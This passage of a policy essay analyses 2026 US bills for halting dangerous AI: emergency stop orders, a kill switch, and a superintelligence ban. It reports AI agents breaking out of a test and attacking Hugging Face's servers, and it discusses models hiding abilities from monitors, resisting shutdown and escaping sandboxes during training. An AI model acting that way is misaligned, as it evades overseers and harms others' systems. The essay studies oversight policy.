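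This is a good idea, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it after the June letter. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day if necessary, and a developer would find it easier to accept a halt from someone who had heard both sides. But a judge has no technical staff, so the quality of the decision would depend on the evidence from the department and the company's outside evaluators.

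### When a kill switch can be used

Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it would let the Homeland Security Secretary give an order only after deciding that a listed incident "has occurred".

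Some of the incidents involve real damage, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses, but a model hiding its abilities from a monitor or interfering with an instruction to shut down would also qualify. The bill therefore requires earlier misbehaviour but not earlier harm, which is a sensible threshold for a model that customers are already using.

The bill fits the events of 2026 less well, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents were on someone else's servers. But the bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology in question to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes him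 as saying that the government needs clear authority "to shut down rogue AI models", but his bill might not have provided that authority in the Hugging Face attack, which made the issue famous.

### What "imminent" means for a danger that appears late

Suppose the model from the 29-day run will learn to break out of its sandbox only during the reinforcement learning that follows. On day 15, the latest checkpoint looks harmless. Could the Commerce Secretary stop the run under the FRONTIER Act?

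The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On this wording, the risk has to be close, but the harm can be further off. If the developer's earlier models had escaped, the Secretary could argue that a material risk existed on day 15, even if nobody would be hurt for months. The developer's lawyers would reply that the Secretary has to wait until the harm itself is near. Otherwise, they would say, every foreseeable and material risk would count as present and the word "imminent" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. Anthropic's draft refers to "near-term" risk, which leaves less room for this argument.

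If the lawyers are right, the Secretary cannot act on day 15 and probably cannot on day 29. Once the agents start using tools, the first evidence of danger and the first damage might come within the same hour. A provisional order takes effect as soon as officials serve it, but someone must first notice and understand the problem, and OpenAI was slow to do that in July.

The standard works much better for a danger that depends on release. Testers would usually have weeks between the end of training and the launch, and the Secretary could suspend the launch if they found something alarming, so waiting would do no harm. The problem is limited to dangers that leave no such interval, namely an agent escaping during training or someone stealing the weights.

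People usually insist on imminence in self-defence because someone who can wait may find a way to avoid using force. The flatmate who sees the revolver has no later chance to grab the man's arm. With a training run, the last good chance to intervene may come weeks before anyone is in danger. A better standard would let officials act when waiting would leave them unable to prevent the harm. Officials could abuse this standard by calling every run the last chance, so they should also have to name the later step at which stopping the run would no longer prevent the harm.

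The bill also does not say how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as "foreseeable and material". A 10% chance of killing 60 people, which is six expected deaths, is surely material. A court might well dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody as immaterial, although that is about 8,000 expected deaths. An official who relied on this standard might find it easier to stop the danger with fewer expected deaths.

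*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, identifies a related gap. Developers would have to report many incidents that hurt nobody, such as a loss of control over a model, but the government could act only against the risk of a very large event. The outside assessors who review the biggest developers would also apply a broader test than the Secretary, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found that the benefits did not outweigh the risk, but the risk was not imminent, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order.

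### Banning something nobody can define

Sanders and Casar want to avoid arguing about each training run. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until the new department issued safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

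Sanders said he didn't think people wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Some employees of the leading companies agreed. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said it could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette. If that comparison is right, it supports a ban rather than a licence, since no one would license companies to risk strangers' lives in this way.

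The sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence changed their definition of it within three weeks. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could have applied to chatbots already on sale. The bill they introduced on September 23 covered an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

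The second version is better but still hard to apply. On a list of 100 kinds of mental work, a model might beat the average adult at 80, the average professional at 45 and the best specialist at 10. It would count as superintelligent only if the law compares it with the average adult. Whoever writes the list could also change the result by splitting mathematics into ten domains or treating law as one. Testers also cannot safely try out a model's ability to disempower humanity.

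Inspectors would find it easier to check for specific abilities. Law firm Crowell & Moring's review *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill's criteria include a system's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. But companies already use AI to speed up their research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If any one of these abilities were enough to trigger the ban, it would cover models that exist today. The sponsors could require several abilities together, but they would then have to explain why a model with all but one of them was safe enough to build.

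Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has an equally vague definition, which covers systems that could "potentially" change themselves in ways that might "plausibly" escape human control. The vagueness does less harm there because the Energy Department would only study such systems, whereas a person facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance what the crime is.

Supporters of a ban have a good reply to part of this. Several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would often have little trouble proving intent. The sponsors would see it as a benefit if an unclear boundary made other developers stay well away from it. They compare the penalties they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

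The ban's main weakness is that a developer could build a prohibited model by accident, which is not true of a nuclear weapon. A developer might train a model for ordinary commercial work and discover afterwards that it exceeded the limit. To prevent that, the law would need a trigger such as a compute threshold. The temporary pause could use such a trigger, but the sponsors' summary does not define "advanced" AI. The pause would stop developers with excellent containment as well as careless ones. It would last until the department was ready, and stopping both is easier to defend for a few months than for several years.

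### The White House and self-policing

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. He seemed to be using the word to mean AI in general. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he had already used the word "hoax" for the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world, and had asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. His administration wants a light federal law that would override state laws. The Associated Press reports that he sees the industry as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market.

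These are reasons to worry about the downsides of restriction, and a long pause might well have large ones, but they don't bear on whether a particular run is dangerous. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in June suggests that it objects less to stopping a model than to having Congress decide when it may stop one.

The voluntary accord of September 29 follows from this position, since it relies on the "self-policing" that Trump has encouraged. No outsider can stop a training run under the accord, whatever the companies' auditors find. Its advantage is that it didn't have to wait for Congress, which had passed none of the bills described here. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Audits that a company can ignore do little to solve that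 problem, although they could supply evidence for a stop order if Congress authorized one.

### After the midterm elections

Voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

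The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of becoming law. In September, Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. Lau and colleagues reported that by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Her new version would displace only less strict state laws, and would add audits for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. These changes would probably please the states and safety campaigners, but could lose her the Republican votes she needs.

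Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, is planning a separate bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law, or on whether that law should override state laws. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting.
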